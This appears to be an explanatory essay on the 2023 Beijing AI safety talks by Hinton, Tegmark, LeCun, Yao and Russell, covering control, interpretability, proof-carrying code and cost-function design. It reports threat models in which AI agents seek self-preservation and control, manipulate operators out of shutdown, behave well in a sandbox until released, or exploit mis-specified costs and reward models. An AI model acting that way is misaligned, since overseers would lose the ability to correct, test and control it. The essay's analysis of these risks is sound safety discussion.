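Hinton then gave a more general reason for unease. He knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. That is correct, but it rests on very little evidence. Only one species, ours, has been far more intelligent than all the others, and no other species designed us, chose what we would learn or could inspect our brains while we grew up. The lack of examples is a good reason not to assume that control will be easy, but it does not help much in estimating how likely control is to fail.

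Hinton offered one consolation, which he called a fairly small advantage. Because these systems were built by people and did not evolve, they might lack the competitive, aggressive goals of hominids (apes and humans), and people might be able to give them ethical principles. He said he was still nervous. He told the audience that he was old and hoped young researchers like them would find out how to have superintelligence without it taking control.

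On 26 July 2025 Hinton brought the argument back to China in a keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" He had already used that title for a talk at MIT, and the abstract (Hinton, 2023) begins almost exactly like the Cambridge one. The most important addition in Shanghai was about the motives of AI agents. According to *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), he said that they will want to survive and to achieve the goals people assign them, and that they will seek more control to achieve those goals.

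This takes away much of the consolation he had offered in Beijing, that machines that did not evolve might not want control if the wish for it came only from evolution. An agent with almost any task has a reason to stay switched on and gain more resources, because both make the task easier to finish. An agent that has to book a thousand hotel rooms cannot book them after someone shuts it down. It needs no aggression or other hominid instincts, only a goal and enough intelligence to see what would get in the way. Much of the evidence on whether real systems reason like this dates from after 2023.

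Hinton also said in Shanghai that people could not simply switch such agents off, because the agents would talk the operators out of it as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. He compared humanity to the owner of a tiger cub, who has to train the animal not to attack or get rid of it before it grows up. He said getting rid of AI was not possible: "we have no way to eliminate it." Jin and Qian recall that in December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. He had also suggested that at least a third of computing resources should go to keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

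With elimination ruled out, the outcome depends on training. Hinton had been moving towards this position since soon after Beijing. In an abstract that the University of Toronto (2023) published for a talk that October, the most urgent research question in AI is how to ensure that such systems never want to take control. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he described a future built on care instead of dominance, in which developers would give AI something like a mother's instincts. A mother and her baby are about the best available exception to the rule he had stated in Beijing, since a baby gets much of what it wants from someone far more intelligent. But mothers acquired those instincts over millions of years of evolution, and Hinton had taken comfort in Beijing from AI's lack of such a history. Developers would have to engineer the instincts deliberately. In June 2026, according to Lichtenberg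 (2026) in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, he still expected AI to become much smarter than people soon.

Hinton told Yicai in Shanghai that countries would cooperate on this problem even while they competed on others, because none of them wants AI to take over. He proposed that each do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results. Like Altman's call to share safety research, this proposal is weakened by the overlap between safety research and product research. But Hinton was asking governments to share something narrower, a way of keeping an AI from wanting power, and a country that found one would lose very little by sharing it.

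### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark had reached a similar conclusion about countries' interests through a different argument in his talk on 9 June 2023. Readers can follow that argument premise by premise in PingWest's captions.

Tegmark began by claiming that a species loses control of its future when it meets a more intelligent one. His examples were the woolly mammoth and the Neanderthals. He said that humans had different goals from theirs and needed the same resources, and that they could not stop us because we were smarter. He added that the worry was an old one, shared by scientists including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. His examples are less clear-cut than he suggested, since scientists still argue about how much the climate contributed to the mammoth's disappearance, and Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and left some of their genes in living people. But Tegmark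 needs only the weaker claim that intelligence gives a decisive advantage when goals conflict. He spent most of his talk on making the goals agree because the danger depends on that conflict.

Tegmark's next premise was that AI might advance very quickly. On his previous visit to China, three years earlier, he had shown a landscape in which elevation represented the difficulty of a task and sea level represented what machines could already do. By 2023 the water had covered programming and some kinds of art. AI research is also on the map. Once the water covers it, machines can design their successors, and the wait for the next version might shrink from a year to a week, a day or an hour. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Tegmark said the laws of physics set a limit, because signals cannot travel faster than light and too much computing hardware in a small space would collapse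 into a black hole. He put that limit at about a million million million times the state of the art.

Even if the limit on machine intelligence is far off, that does not show that machines will approach it quickly. Developing new AI systems takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips, electricity and time. A clever researcher can use less of these but cannot do without them. A milder version of the premise is still persuasive, because if machines improved only ten times as fast as in 2023, laws and safety research would have a tenth of the time to keep up.

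Tegmark argued that while people believed AI only gave its owner power, every country wanted to get it first. Once they accept that it could end civilisation for everyone, he said, the incentives change completely, because no country would survive. He called the competition a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, and said that East and West had the same reason to build AI no faster than they could control it. He found this hopeful, and compared the problem to climate change, which also crosses borders. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, had said much the same thing beside him at Tsinghua University the day before, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023).

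The likelihood of disaster determines how completely the incentives change. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A country values winning the race with its AI under control at 10 and a rival doing the same at −10. If both go carefully and share the benefits, each gets 5. Extinction counts as −100. If either country races, there is some chance that the winner loses control, and if both race, each is equally likely to win.

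| The country's choice | Its rival's choice | Value if the risk is 1% | Value if the risk is 10% | Value if the risk is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go carefully | Go carefully | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Race | Go carefully | 8.9 | −1 | −100 |
| Go carefully | Race | −10.9 | −19 | −100 |
| Race | Race | −1 | −10 | −100 |

At a risk of 1 per cent, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had been careful. Tegmark's phrase describes the situation at 100 per cent, where racing never benefits either country. At 10 per cent, which is closer to Hinton's estimate, each country prefers to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or being cautious. With these numbers, a country's best choice begins to depend on its rival's at a risk of about 4.5 per cent.

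So Tegmark is right that believing in the danger changes governments' incentives, even if they are far from certain of it. But a shared belief is not enough to stop a race. At middling risks, each government also needs good reason to think the other is holding back, which brings back Altman's problem of verification. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, since nearly every government formally accepted the danger in the 1990s and global emissions were still reaching record highs three decades later. A government that puts the risk below the threshold has no reason to hold back, and governments that want to race have a motive to estimate it that low.

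### Software that carries its own proof

Tegmark divided the task of control into making an individual AI do what its owner wants and making sure that owners, including companies and possible terrorists, use it well. He spent most of the talk on the first task, which is technical, and proposed mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights and activations how it computes its answers.

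Tegmark described three levels of ambition for understanding AI systems. The first is to learn how far to trust a system, as a driver wants to know whether the brakes work without understanding the car. The second is to use that understanding to make the system more trustworthy. He wanted to go further and extract the knowledge from the network altogether.

Tegmark's plan starts with an ordinary neural network, because training is a very good way to discover how to do something. Automated tools then work out what the network has learned and rewrite it as conventional software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it will behave as required. The computer checks the proof first and will not run the software if the proof is missing or wrong. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. He compared it to a virus checker in reverse, because it blocks every program that has not been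 proven safe, rather than only those shown to be malicious.

He used Go to explain why testing alone is not enough. Programs had beaten the best human players, but researchers later found a trick that let a human win, which most people in the hall probably believed was no longer possible. The player lets the program surround some of his stones while he builds a larger loop around the program's stones. If the loop is big enough, the program reacts too late. One member of the team beat a leading program this way more than half the time, without a computer's help. Millions of ordinary games had not exposed the flaw, but a proof also covers games that nobody has thought of playing.

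### A worked example: addition on a circle

Tegmark's clearest example of extracting knowledge was addition modulo 59, in which the count starts again at 0 after 58. So 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 − 59 = 11. His group at MIT trained a small network on some of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums and held back the rest to test whether it could work them out.

The network receives no information about what a number is. It starts with 59 unrelated symbols and gives each one a random position in an internal space with many dimensions. A network that merely memorises its training sums leaves these positions disordered and fails on sums it was not trained on. In the successful case, Tegmark said, all the points suddenly fell on a flat plane and formed a circle.

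The circle works because turning is the same thing as adding. Place the number n at an angle of n × 360/59 degrees, which is about 6.1 degrees for each step. Then 40 lies at 244.07 degrees and 30 at 183.05. Add the angles to get 427.12 degrees, take away a full turn, and 67.12 remains, which is the position of 11. Nobody has to program the restart after 58, because a circle closes on itself. A network does not store angles as such, but it can store each point's two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It can then combine them with the school identities

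cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

These give the coordinates of the answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data. The arrangement also automatically makes a + b equal b + a. When the group trained a network on ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap around, the points formed a straight line instead.

Neighbouring answers on the circle are only six degrees apart, so a slight inaccuracy can produce the wrong number. Tegmark's group simplified the network by adding a penalty during training for every connection, and a larger one for connections between distant units, so that the wiring became sparse and short. The brain also favours short connections, because long ones take more space, energy and time. The network separated into distinct modules. One did the circle calculation, another did the sum in a different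 way, and the last layer combined the results, somewhat like a vote, so that an error in one module did not spoil the answer.

A person who understands all this can replace the network with one line of code that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 59. The proof is easy here because a laptop can instantly check all 3,481 sums. For a table too large to check entry by entry, the two identities would be the core of a general proof.

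Tegmark described an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, to predict the next move in the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, with no rules or picture of a board, yet inside it they found a representation of the 8 × 8 board and the pieces on it. Tegmark cited this against the idea, which LeCun had just repeated, that language models have no model of the world. For his own plan, the result means that there is more to extract from a network than arithmetic. He also described a tool from his group that took about an hour to find the change of coordinates that removes a false singularity at the edge of a black hole, which had taken physicists 17 years.

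### What the proof would have to prove

The plan does not require people to be as clever as the machine, which is its great merit. Finding a proof can be very hard even when checking it is easy. For example, it takes some effort to find the factors of 8,051 but only a few seconds to confirm that 83 and 97 multiply to 8,051. Tegmark proposed letting the superintelligence write the proof, however long, and checking it with a program short enough for a person to understand every line. Mathematicians already use computer proof checkers built on this principle.

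Proof checking also partly answers Hinton. Even a machine that is brilliant at deceiving people can't use flattery or threats to get a false proof past a checker, because the checker accepts only valid steps. Tegmark told the audience that he would never trust something much more intelligent than people without a proof, but would trust it with one, because no amount of intelligence makes the impossible possible.

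But the checker confirms only that the software meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must and must not do. Everybody agrees on the specification for addition modulo 59, but nobody has written one for an assistant that answers a minister's letters, and the rule "do not manipulate the reader" has no agreed mathematical form. A proof about the program's output would also need assumptions about how readers react, which could be false. If people wrote the specification badly, a superintelligence could meet it exactly and still do harm, even with a correct proof. Tegmark did not take up this problem in Beijing. Narrower guarantees look much more attainable, for example that a program will never send data outside a certain network or exceed a set dose on a medical pump.

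Scale is another difficulty. It took a group of researchers to interpret the circle in a network that did a single sum. Large language models have billions of weights or more, and some of what they know, such as what makes a paragraph sound sarcastic, may not have a short form that anyone could write as code. Tegmark expected AI tools to solve this by automating the extraction. At Tsinghua he had also suggested that AI could help to explain itself and prove its own safety. He thought that extracted code would run more efficiently too, because whenever his group worked out how a language model did something, the method turned out to be clumsy. He cited the brain, which runs on 20 watts, as evidence that AI systems could use far less energy. Hinton had attributed the same difference to the extra energy digital machines use so that a mind can be copied exactly. If Tegmark is right, digital machines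 could eventually keep that ability while using much less energy, which would make Hinton's worry more pressing.

LeCun, who spoke just before Tegmark, wanted to build safety limits into the design. Tegmark joked that LeCun had called him a doomer, even though he was more optimistic than LeCun about understanding future systems. He had a point, since his plan is more ambitious than LeCun's, but it is mostly a research programme, and very few people were working on it in 2023. He invited the audience to join them.

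### Approval before release

Tegmark wanted to address the second half of the problem, the people who own the machines, by regulating powerful AI a bit more like biotechnology. A company that discovers a medicine has to persuade government experts that the benefits outweigh the harms before selling it. A similar review for the most powerful AI systems would put all companies under the same rules, so no firm would lose business by being careful. Biotechnology has flourished under such rules, he said, while civilian nuclear power suffered because its safety was too weak and accidents like Chernobyl and Fukushima frightened investors away. He overstated the last point, at least for China, which had more reactors under construction in 2023 than any other country.

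The comparison with medicines works well for harms that begin when customers get the product, such as fraud or help with making weapons, but less well for loss of control, the danger he had come to talk about. A drug in a trial can hurt only the people who take it, and the company can stop the trial. An AI system capable enough to escape human control might do so in the laboratory, during training or testing, before any official had seen an application. The pause letter had called for a pause in training itself, and a review that followed his reasoning would also have to start there, by requiring permission to train.

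The pause would have restrained mainly Western companies and left Chinese ones free to continue, so it was easy to support in Beijing and hard to sell in Washington. Six months mattered little while Chinese laboratories were behind, but a longer halt would have needed a Chinese commitment. The letter's only means of getting one was a request that governments step in if companies did not stop quickly. Tegmark praised China's habit of thinking in centuries and asked it to help lead research on making AI trustworthy and to use its growing influence on international rules, but he did not ask his audience to commit to a halt.

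## LeCun's case that the danger can be engineered away

LeCun agreed with Tegmark that nobody should trust today's language models. If superintelligence turned out to be one of them, he told the Beijing audience, "of course we should be scared", because such systems are not controllable. He was calm because he expected researchers to replace them with a different design, into which engineers could build safety limits. His reassurance therefore depends on a technological forecast, and nearly all of his talk on 9 June was about technology. In his abstract for a talk with the same title at Harvard in May, in the Kempner Institute's *Towards Machines That Can Learn, Reason and Plan* (2023), he also said that current language models "fall short".

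### What he thought language models lacked

LeCun began by arguing that machines learn badly. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with detailed maps and expensive sensors still had no completely reliable self-driving car. Software could pass law and medical exams, but no household robot could clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns in minutes. He concluded that researchers were missing something major.

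LeCun blamed part of the gap on fixed computation. A language model passes its input through the same number of layers for each token, however hard the question. If a user asks for a one-word answer on whether 7 is prime, and then on whether a 300-digit number is, the model takes the same number of steps for both, though the second question needs far more work. LeCun borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, automatic thought (System 1) and slow, deliberate thought (System 2), and said language models have only System 1.

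But the limit applies to each token, not to the whole answer. A model that writes out its working gets another pass through its layers for every token, so a harder problem can receive more computation. LeCun did not discuss this in Beijing. He came closer in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive Manyika, where he granted that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He called this a very primitive form of search and said such systems are "no longer pure LLMs". Under that definition, a language model that gets around the limit is not a counterexample to his argument.

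LeCun next argued that language models learn about the world only through text, which leaves out much of what people know. He cited an experiment in which babies saw a toy car roll off a platform and seem to float. Five-month-olds were not surprised, but ten-month-olds stared, because they had learned from watching the world that unsupported objects fall. A model trained only on text has no such experience to check its sentences against. When a colleague asked a language model about a rap album that LeCun had supposedly released, it made up a story.

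The Othello network that Tegmark described in the next talk is a counterexample to the strongest form of this claim, since it had worked out a board from lists of moves. But a 64-square board is far simpler than a kitchen, and LeCun still makes the claim. According to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on a speech he gave in Seoul that October, he repeated the driving comparison and said that language had proved easy for machines and the real world hard. He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he attributed to the predictable sequences in those subjects.

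LeCun also said that language models cannot plan an answer. He told Zhu Jun, who asked the questions after the talk, that a person giving a speech plans its course in advance and improvises only the wording, if anything, whereas a language model produces one token after another.

### The error formula

LeCun used a short calculation to argue that this habit is fatal. He pictured all possible answers to a question as an enormous tree that forks at every token, with the correct answers in one small part of it. If each token has a probability e of leaving that part, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

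P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, each token multiplies the chance of a correct answer by 0.99. The chance falls to a half after 69 tokens, or about fifty words, to about 37 per cent after 100 tokens, and to under 1 per cent after 500. LeCun called this an exponentially diverging process and said that, without a new design, the only remedy was to make e as small as possible.

| Chance of error per token (e) | Correct after 100 tokens | Correct after 500 tokens | Correct after 10,000 tokens |
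|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 37% |

A smaller e buys a lot, as the table shows, but on LeCun's assumptions a long enough answer always fails.

The assumption that does the damage is that e stays the same however long the answer gets. Independence matters less than it seems to. Let e₁ be the chance that the first token goes wrong, e₂ the chance that the second does if the first was right, and so on. The chance of a correct answer is then exactly

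P = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃) … (1 − eₙ)

whether or not the errors are independent. If these chances shrink quickly enough as the answer goes on, P levels off above zero. LeCun's formula follows only if they don't shrink.

He also assumed that once a token takes an answer out of the correct part of the tree, the answer cannot return. But a model can write a wrong figure and correct it two lines later, and most readers would accept the result. Such an error never took the answer out of the correct part, so it should not count towards e. One in a hundred may be a fair rate for all errors, but it is probably far too high for errors that a model cannot correct.

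In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues dispute the idea that every token is equally likely to be wrong. They cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and argue that the rest get more predictable as an answer goes on. Suppose a 500-token answer has 45 key tokens, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, and the other tokens are always right. The chance that the whole answer is correct is then 0.99⁴⁵, or 64 per cent. It stays the same for a 5,000-token answer with 45 key tokens, but drops to about 1 per cent if there are 450.

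Concentrating errors in a few key tokens therefore doesn't prevent LeCun's exponential decline unless the number of those tokens grows more slowly than the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this slower growth as a hypothesis, and they admit that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark. Their 9 per cent is a share, and if that share stays constant, the decline is still exponential, only slower.

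Errors can also make later errors more likely, which is worse than if errors were independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula in which mistakes stay in the text that the model reads and raise the failure rate at each later step. If the rate starts at 1 per cent and grows by 1 per cent of itself at every step, it reaches 2.7 per cent by step 100. The formula is illustrative and is not fitted to data.

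In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic. They found that a formula with two parameters predicted accuracy well in most cases. They attribute the mistakes to small errors that build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, until they cross a threshold. This supports LeCun on tasks where every digit has to be right. The decline in accuracy is also steady and predictable, which Raju and Netrapalli contrast with claims that reasoning collapses on long tasks.

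Developers can partly remedy this by having the model answer the same question several times and taking the majority answer, which works when different attempts go wrong in different places. Arbuzov and colleagues report that this raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points without any further training. It doesn't help when the model never learned a fact, since every attempt then fails in the same way. Researchers still take LeCun's worry seriously. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats a model's inability to take back an early error as the main structural weakness of this way of generating text.

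### Planning by minimising costs

LeCun's alternative, objective-driven AI, comes from a paper he had posted for comment about a year before the conference. A perception module estimates the present state of the world. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model, which LeCun called the centrepiece, predicts the state that would follow each action, and a cost module scores the predicted states, with a high score for a bad one. The system then adjusts the proposed actions until the total cost is as low as it can get, and only then acts. In symbols, if s is a state, a an action and f the world model,

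sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

and the system looks for the actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … that make C(s₁) + C(s₂) + C(s₃) + … smallest. Engineers who control industrial processes do something similar, which they call model predictive control.

For example, a delivery robot might have to reach a table 10 metres away while children play on the floor beyond the 6-metre mark. Its world model predicts that a command to move *a* metres will move it that far. The task cost is (10 − *a*)², so it falls as the robot gets closer to the table. The safety cost is zero up to 6 metres and 100 × (*a* − 6)² after that. The robot would go all 10 metres if it minimised only the task cost, but the sum of the two costs is lowest at 6.04 metres, so it stops there.

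Training changes a network's weights, but this search leaves them fixed and changes only the planned actions while the system works on a problem. The system can therefore spend longer on hard problems, which addresses LeCun's complaint about fixed computation. For routine matters, his design can skip the search and react directly, as a practised driver does.

Long tasks need plans at several levels. LeCun's example was a trip from New York to Beijing, where the system might try to minimize the distance left to travel. The top-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means going down to the street and finding a taxi, and going down to the street means standing up and walking to the door, and so on down to movements that last milliseconds. He admitted that nobody knew how to make machines learn to plan this way, and that nobody had built the whole architecture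 or proved that it would work.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the cost module as having two parts. The intrinsic cost, which training cannot alter, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a breach of a hard-coded rule. The critic is a network that learns to predict the intrinsic cost of future states, so that the system can avoid trouble. LeCun said that such a machine would necessarily have something like emotions, because fear is the expectation of a bad outcome and elation the expectation of a good one.

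### Predicting without the pixels

LeCun wanted world models to learn mostly from video, but the method behind language models does not carry over easily. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, since there may be only 50,000 of them. But a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, and no system can list them all. A network that has to predict the next frame produces an average of everything that might happen. If a car might turn left or right, the average is a blur on both sides of the road. LeCun showed the audience blurry predictions like this from his own group's earlier work.

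His solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the present frame into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a similar network does the same to the next frame. A predictor is then meant to predict the second representation from the first. The representations can keep the position and speed of the car and leave out the flicker of leaves beside the road, which is unpredictable and irrelevant to driving. LeCun later compared this with physics, where the pressure of a gas can be predicted from its temperature without knowing the position of every molecule.

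The networks can easily make every prediction perfect by turning every frame into the same list of numbers, but then the system learns nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, his group adds two penalties during training. One applies when any number in the list varies too little from one image to the next, and the other when two numbers vary together, so that each has to carry information of its own.

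His evidence that this works came mainly from still images. A model called I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representation of hidden parts of a picture, scored about 81 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects. LeCun said this was similar to methods that also train on artificially distorted copies of each picture. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported from a Meta event a few days later that the best of those methods still beat it, though I-JEPA needed less computing power than many competitors. Recognising objects in pictures is also very different from planning a journey. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now runs AMI Labs, a company developing world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding, and that papers from researchers in his circle showed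 in May 2026 that current models of this type were still brittle.

### Why he expected such a machine to obey

LeCun said there is basically no way to ensure that a language model's output is safe. Its developers can train it on good examples, but nothing checks each new answer against a rule before the model gives it. An objective-driven system checks every plan against its safety objectives, and LeCun said this could "guarantee" that the system meets them. In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview from later in 2023, he said that such a system "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails.

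The delivery robot shows that a penalty alone can't provide the guarantee. It stopped 4 centimetres past the line because adding penalties together produces a compromise, and a more urgent delivery would have taken it further. A strict limit has to rule out every plan that crosses the line, however much crossing it would help the task. Even then, the limit applies only to what the world model predicts. If a polished floor carries the robot 10 per cent further than predicted, a plan to stop at 6 metres ends at 6.6, among the children. LeCun's design is still an improvement on a system with no explicit limits, since engineers would at least know which line the robot was meant to respect and could measure how far the predictions were off.

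He also denied that a very intelligent machine would want power. He told TIME that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are clever but mostly solitary and don't want to rule anyone. In Beijing, Hinton had taken some comfort from the same idea about evolution. But a machine with a goal may seek control because control helps it reach the goal, as Hinton argued in Shanghai two years later, and LeCun's design is built around goals. LeCun would have to answer that the safety costs would forbid this, so his argument depends entirely on writing them correctly.

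### The turbojet

Zhu asked LeCun to preview that month's Munk Debate in Toronto, where he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell would face Tegmark and Bengio. LeCun said they would argue that careful engineering could easily reduce or remove AI's risks, not that AI posed none.

LeCun argued that nobody can yet say whether superintelligence can be made safe, because nobody has a design for it. An aeronautical engineer asked in 1930 to make a turbojet safe would have asked what a turbojet was. Engineers then invented it and worked on it for decades, and now people cross oceans on two engines "with incredible safety". Most people don't know how engineers achieved this, so he found it unsurprising that they can't imagine how to make a superintelligent system safe either. Once a design exists, perhaps one like his own, people can discuss how to make it safe. He was "pretty sure" they would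 succeed, though he said it would not be easy.

LeCun's turbojet comparison is a good reply to anyone who claims to have shown that control is impossible, but it is much weaker support for his own confidence. If it is premature to call superintelligence unsafe before a design exists, it is equally premature to be pretty sure that engineers will make it safe. Many inventions never became safe enough to use, and people remember the turbojet because it did.

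Aviation also became safe partly through accidents. TIME said in an editor's note to the interview that thousands of passengers had died in the process. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, went into service in 1952 after extensive testing, but two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954 because of metal fatigue that the tests had not revealed. Investigators recovered wreckage and found the cause, and their findings changed how companies build aircraft. Hinton and Tegmark fear an AI accident that would leave nobody able to investigate the cause and fix it.

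LeCun rejected the idea that one mistake could do so much damage. He told TIME that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand people without testing it. Kahn quotes him as saying that people "are not stupid enough" to hand great power to systems they have not tested in sandboxes (closed computer environments). But unlike a jet, a system clever enough to plan might work out that it was in a sandbox and behave well until it was out.

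Kahn pointed out that LeCun's optimism suited his employer. Meta gave away many of its models, and LeCun said that companies calling for licences wanted to hold back open-source competitors. He conceded to TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion to some extent. He was still as unworried after he left, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), though by then he had a company that depended on his alternative.

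### When the costs are wrong

Zhu, who had read LeCun's paper, shared a concern someone had posted in the online comments, that the intrinsic cost might not work as specified. The video froze before he finished. LeCun answered that designing the costs would not be trivial but would be "fairly straightforward", with a lot of careful engineering and fine-tuning. Engineers might have to train some of the costs by having the system produce many outputs, getting someone or something to rate them, and training a network to predict the ratings. LeCun thought aligning the costs with human values was "eminently doable". He also thought that getting it wrong once would not let AI escape and take over the world, because engineers would have many ways to refine the system before they deployed it.

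LeCun compared such a network to the reward models that developers use with chatbots. Like those models, it can give good ratings to outputs that only look good. It may also misjudge situations unlike those it trained on. Freezing the network after training, to prevent tampering, would also keep anyone from correcting these errors.

Searching for the best plan makes such mistakes more dangerous, because a better search finds more of them. Suppose the system compares a million plans, and in every 100,000 the cost network wrongly scores one harmful plan as excellent. About ten harmful plans will look excellent, and because the system picks the plan with the lowest cost, it may well choose one of them.

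Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, had made this argument in detail a month before the conference. LeCun's paper suggests intrinsic costs that resemble hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes replies that a machine that wants to keep its battery full has a reason to get control of the power supply, in case people decline to recharge it. The paper also suggests that a machine could find human joy and praise rewarding. Byrnes imagines one that straps people to beds and gives them heroin so that they thank it all day. He guesses that some failure of this kind, though not necessarily that exact one, would be pretty likely. He thinks the problem can be solved in principle, since ordinary people care about one another, but says nobody knows how to write the code.

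LeCun's best answer to this came in the TIME interview, where he compared designing guardrails to designing laws. Societies do manage with imperfect laws, but they also have judges who can decide that a clever scheme breaks the spirit of a law, and police who are stronger than most offenders. No judge interprets a cost function, so the system can do anything the function doesn't penalize, and the people who would have to correct the system may be less capable than it is.

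Zhu then asked whether symbolic logic could express some of the limits. LeCun was very sceptical, because his system improves a plan by following the slope of the function it minimizes, and a rule that is simply true or false has no slope to follow. He preferred smooth substitutes, like the robot's penalty that grows with every centimetre past the line, and would use slower kinds of search only where no substitute existed. He pointed out that engineers already train classifiers by reducing a smooth measure that is never lower than the actual error, so pushing it to zero removes the errors too. That is reassuring when the measure can reach zero. His position was far from that of Tegmark, who wanted a proof of exact rules before any software could run.

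### The five-year forecast

LeCun made the forecast in answer to Zhu's opening question, whether factual errors and inconsistencies are unavoidable in models meant to produce varied answers. He said the problem came from generating text one token at a time, and that no improvement within that method could fix it. "Certainly within 5 years", he said, nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive language models, because they are "not fixable". A few days later, according to Kahn, he predicted in Paris that better algorithms would almost completely replace these models within a few years.

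A more modest forecast, such as that developers would add planning and search to language models, would have been much more likely to prove right. His actual forecast matters for safety because he had told the same audience that a superintelligent language model would be frightening. In Seoul in October 2026, with about twenty months left in the forecast and language models still widely used, he said the next breakthrough would come from world models.

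## How Chinese researchers and officials responded

Chinese speakers at the conference mostly accepted that very capable AI could be dangerous, but differed over how much attention the danger deserved relative to the technology's benefits. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean, treated how to control such systems as an open problem. The vice minister who addressed the opening session talked mainly about growth.

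### The dialogue between Yao and Russell

Yao and Russell held their conversation at the safety forum on 10 June. Russell attended in person, according to Interconnected, a bilingual technology newsletter.

Yao said that people had to solve their own problems before they thought about controlling AI. In the rough English of Wallstreetcn's report, he seems to ask how to stop people from building powerful machines to serve their own goals at others' expense. He also warned against assuming that machines are fair. He said that a machine might try to change how people behave or, more accurately, that its owner might want to, and that complex programs would hide the intention.

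A simple formula shows how easy it would be to hide. Suppose a machine scores each possible action by adding up what everyone affected gains or loses (u), with a weight (w) for each person:

score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + … + wₙuₙ

Concordia AI describes one theme of the dialogue as making AI decisions reflect everyone's interests. For a shopping assistant with one owner and nine users, this means choosing fair weights for their interests. The assistant can recommend product A, which is worth 9 to the owner and −2 to each user, or product B, which is worth 1 to each of the ten people. If every weight is 1, A scores 9 − 18 = −9 and B scores 10, so the assistant recommends B. If the owner's weight is 1 and everyone else's is 0, A scores 9 and B scores 1, so the assistant recommends A, and the users see only the recommendation.

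Solving alignment in the usual sense would not remove this worry, because an assistant that follows its owner's weights exactly is under perfect control. Tegmark had raised the same problem at the end of his talk, where he proposed that governments approve powerful systems before release. But reviewers would have to find out what a system favours, and a real neural network's preferences, if that is the right word, are somewhere in billions of numbers rather than in a short list of weights, one per person.

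Russell's main scientific complaint bears directly on this. He wanted AI to be a science in the sense that aeronautics is one, where engineers can relate an aeroplane's shape and engines to the property they want, which is that it stays in the air. The lift on a wing, for instance, is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing's area and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. With air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, a speed of 80 metres per second, a wing of 122 square metres and C at 1.6, the lift is about 750,000 newtons, enough to hold up 76 tonnes. An engineer can work this out before anyone builds the aeroplane.

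Russell said nobody can do the equivalent for a large language model, because nobody understands what happens inside it or even knows what properties it has. This was a little too sweeping, since researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in guessing the next word will fall as they add data and computing power. But they can't predict from this whether the model will help a stranger make a poison. They have to test it, and the results cover only the questions they asked. LeCun, who had used jet engines the day before to argue for confidence, could reply that his own design would be easier to analyse because engineers would write its goals, though this wasn't true of the systems companies were selling.

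Russell did not think large language models were AGI. He called them one piece of a puzzle and said nobody knew what the finished picture would look like or which pieces were missing. In his view, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not really "answer" questions, because they did not understand the world. This is close to LeCun's opinion of language models, but Russell was still worried about where AI companies were going.

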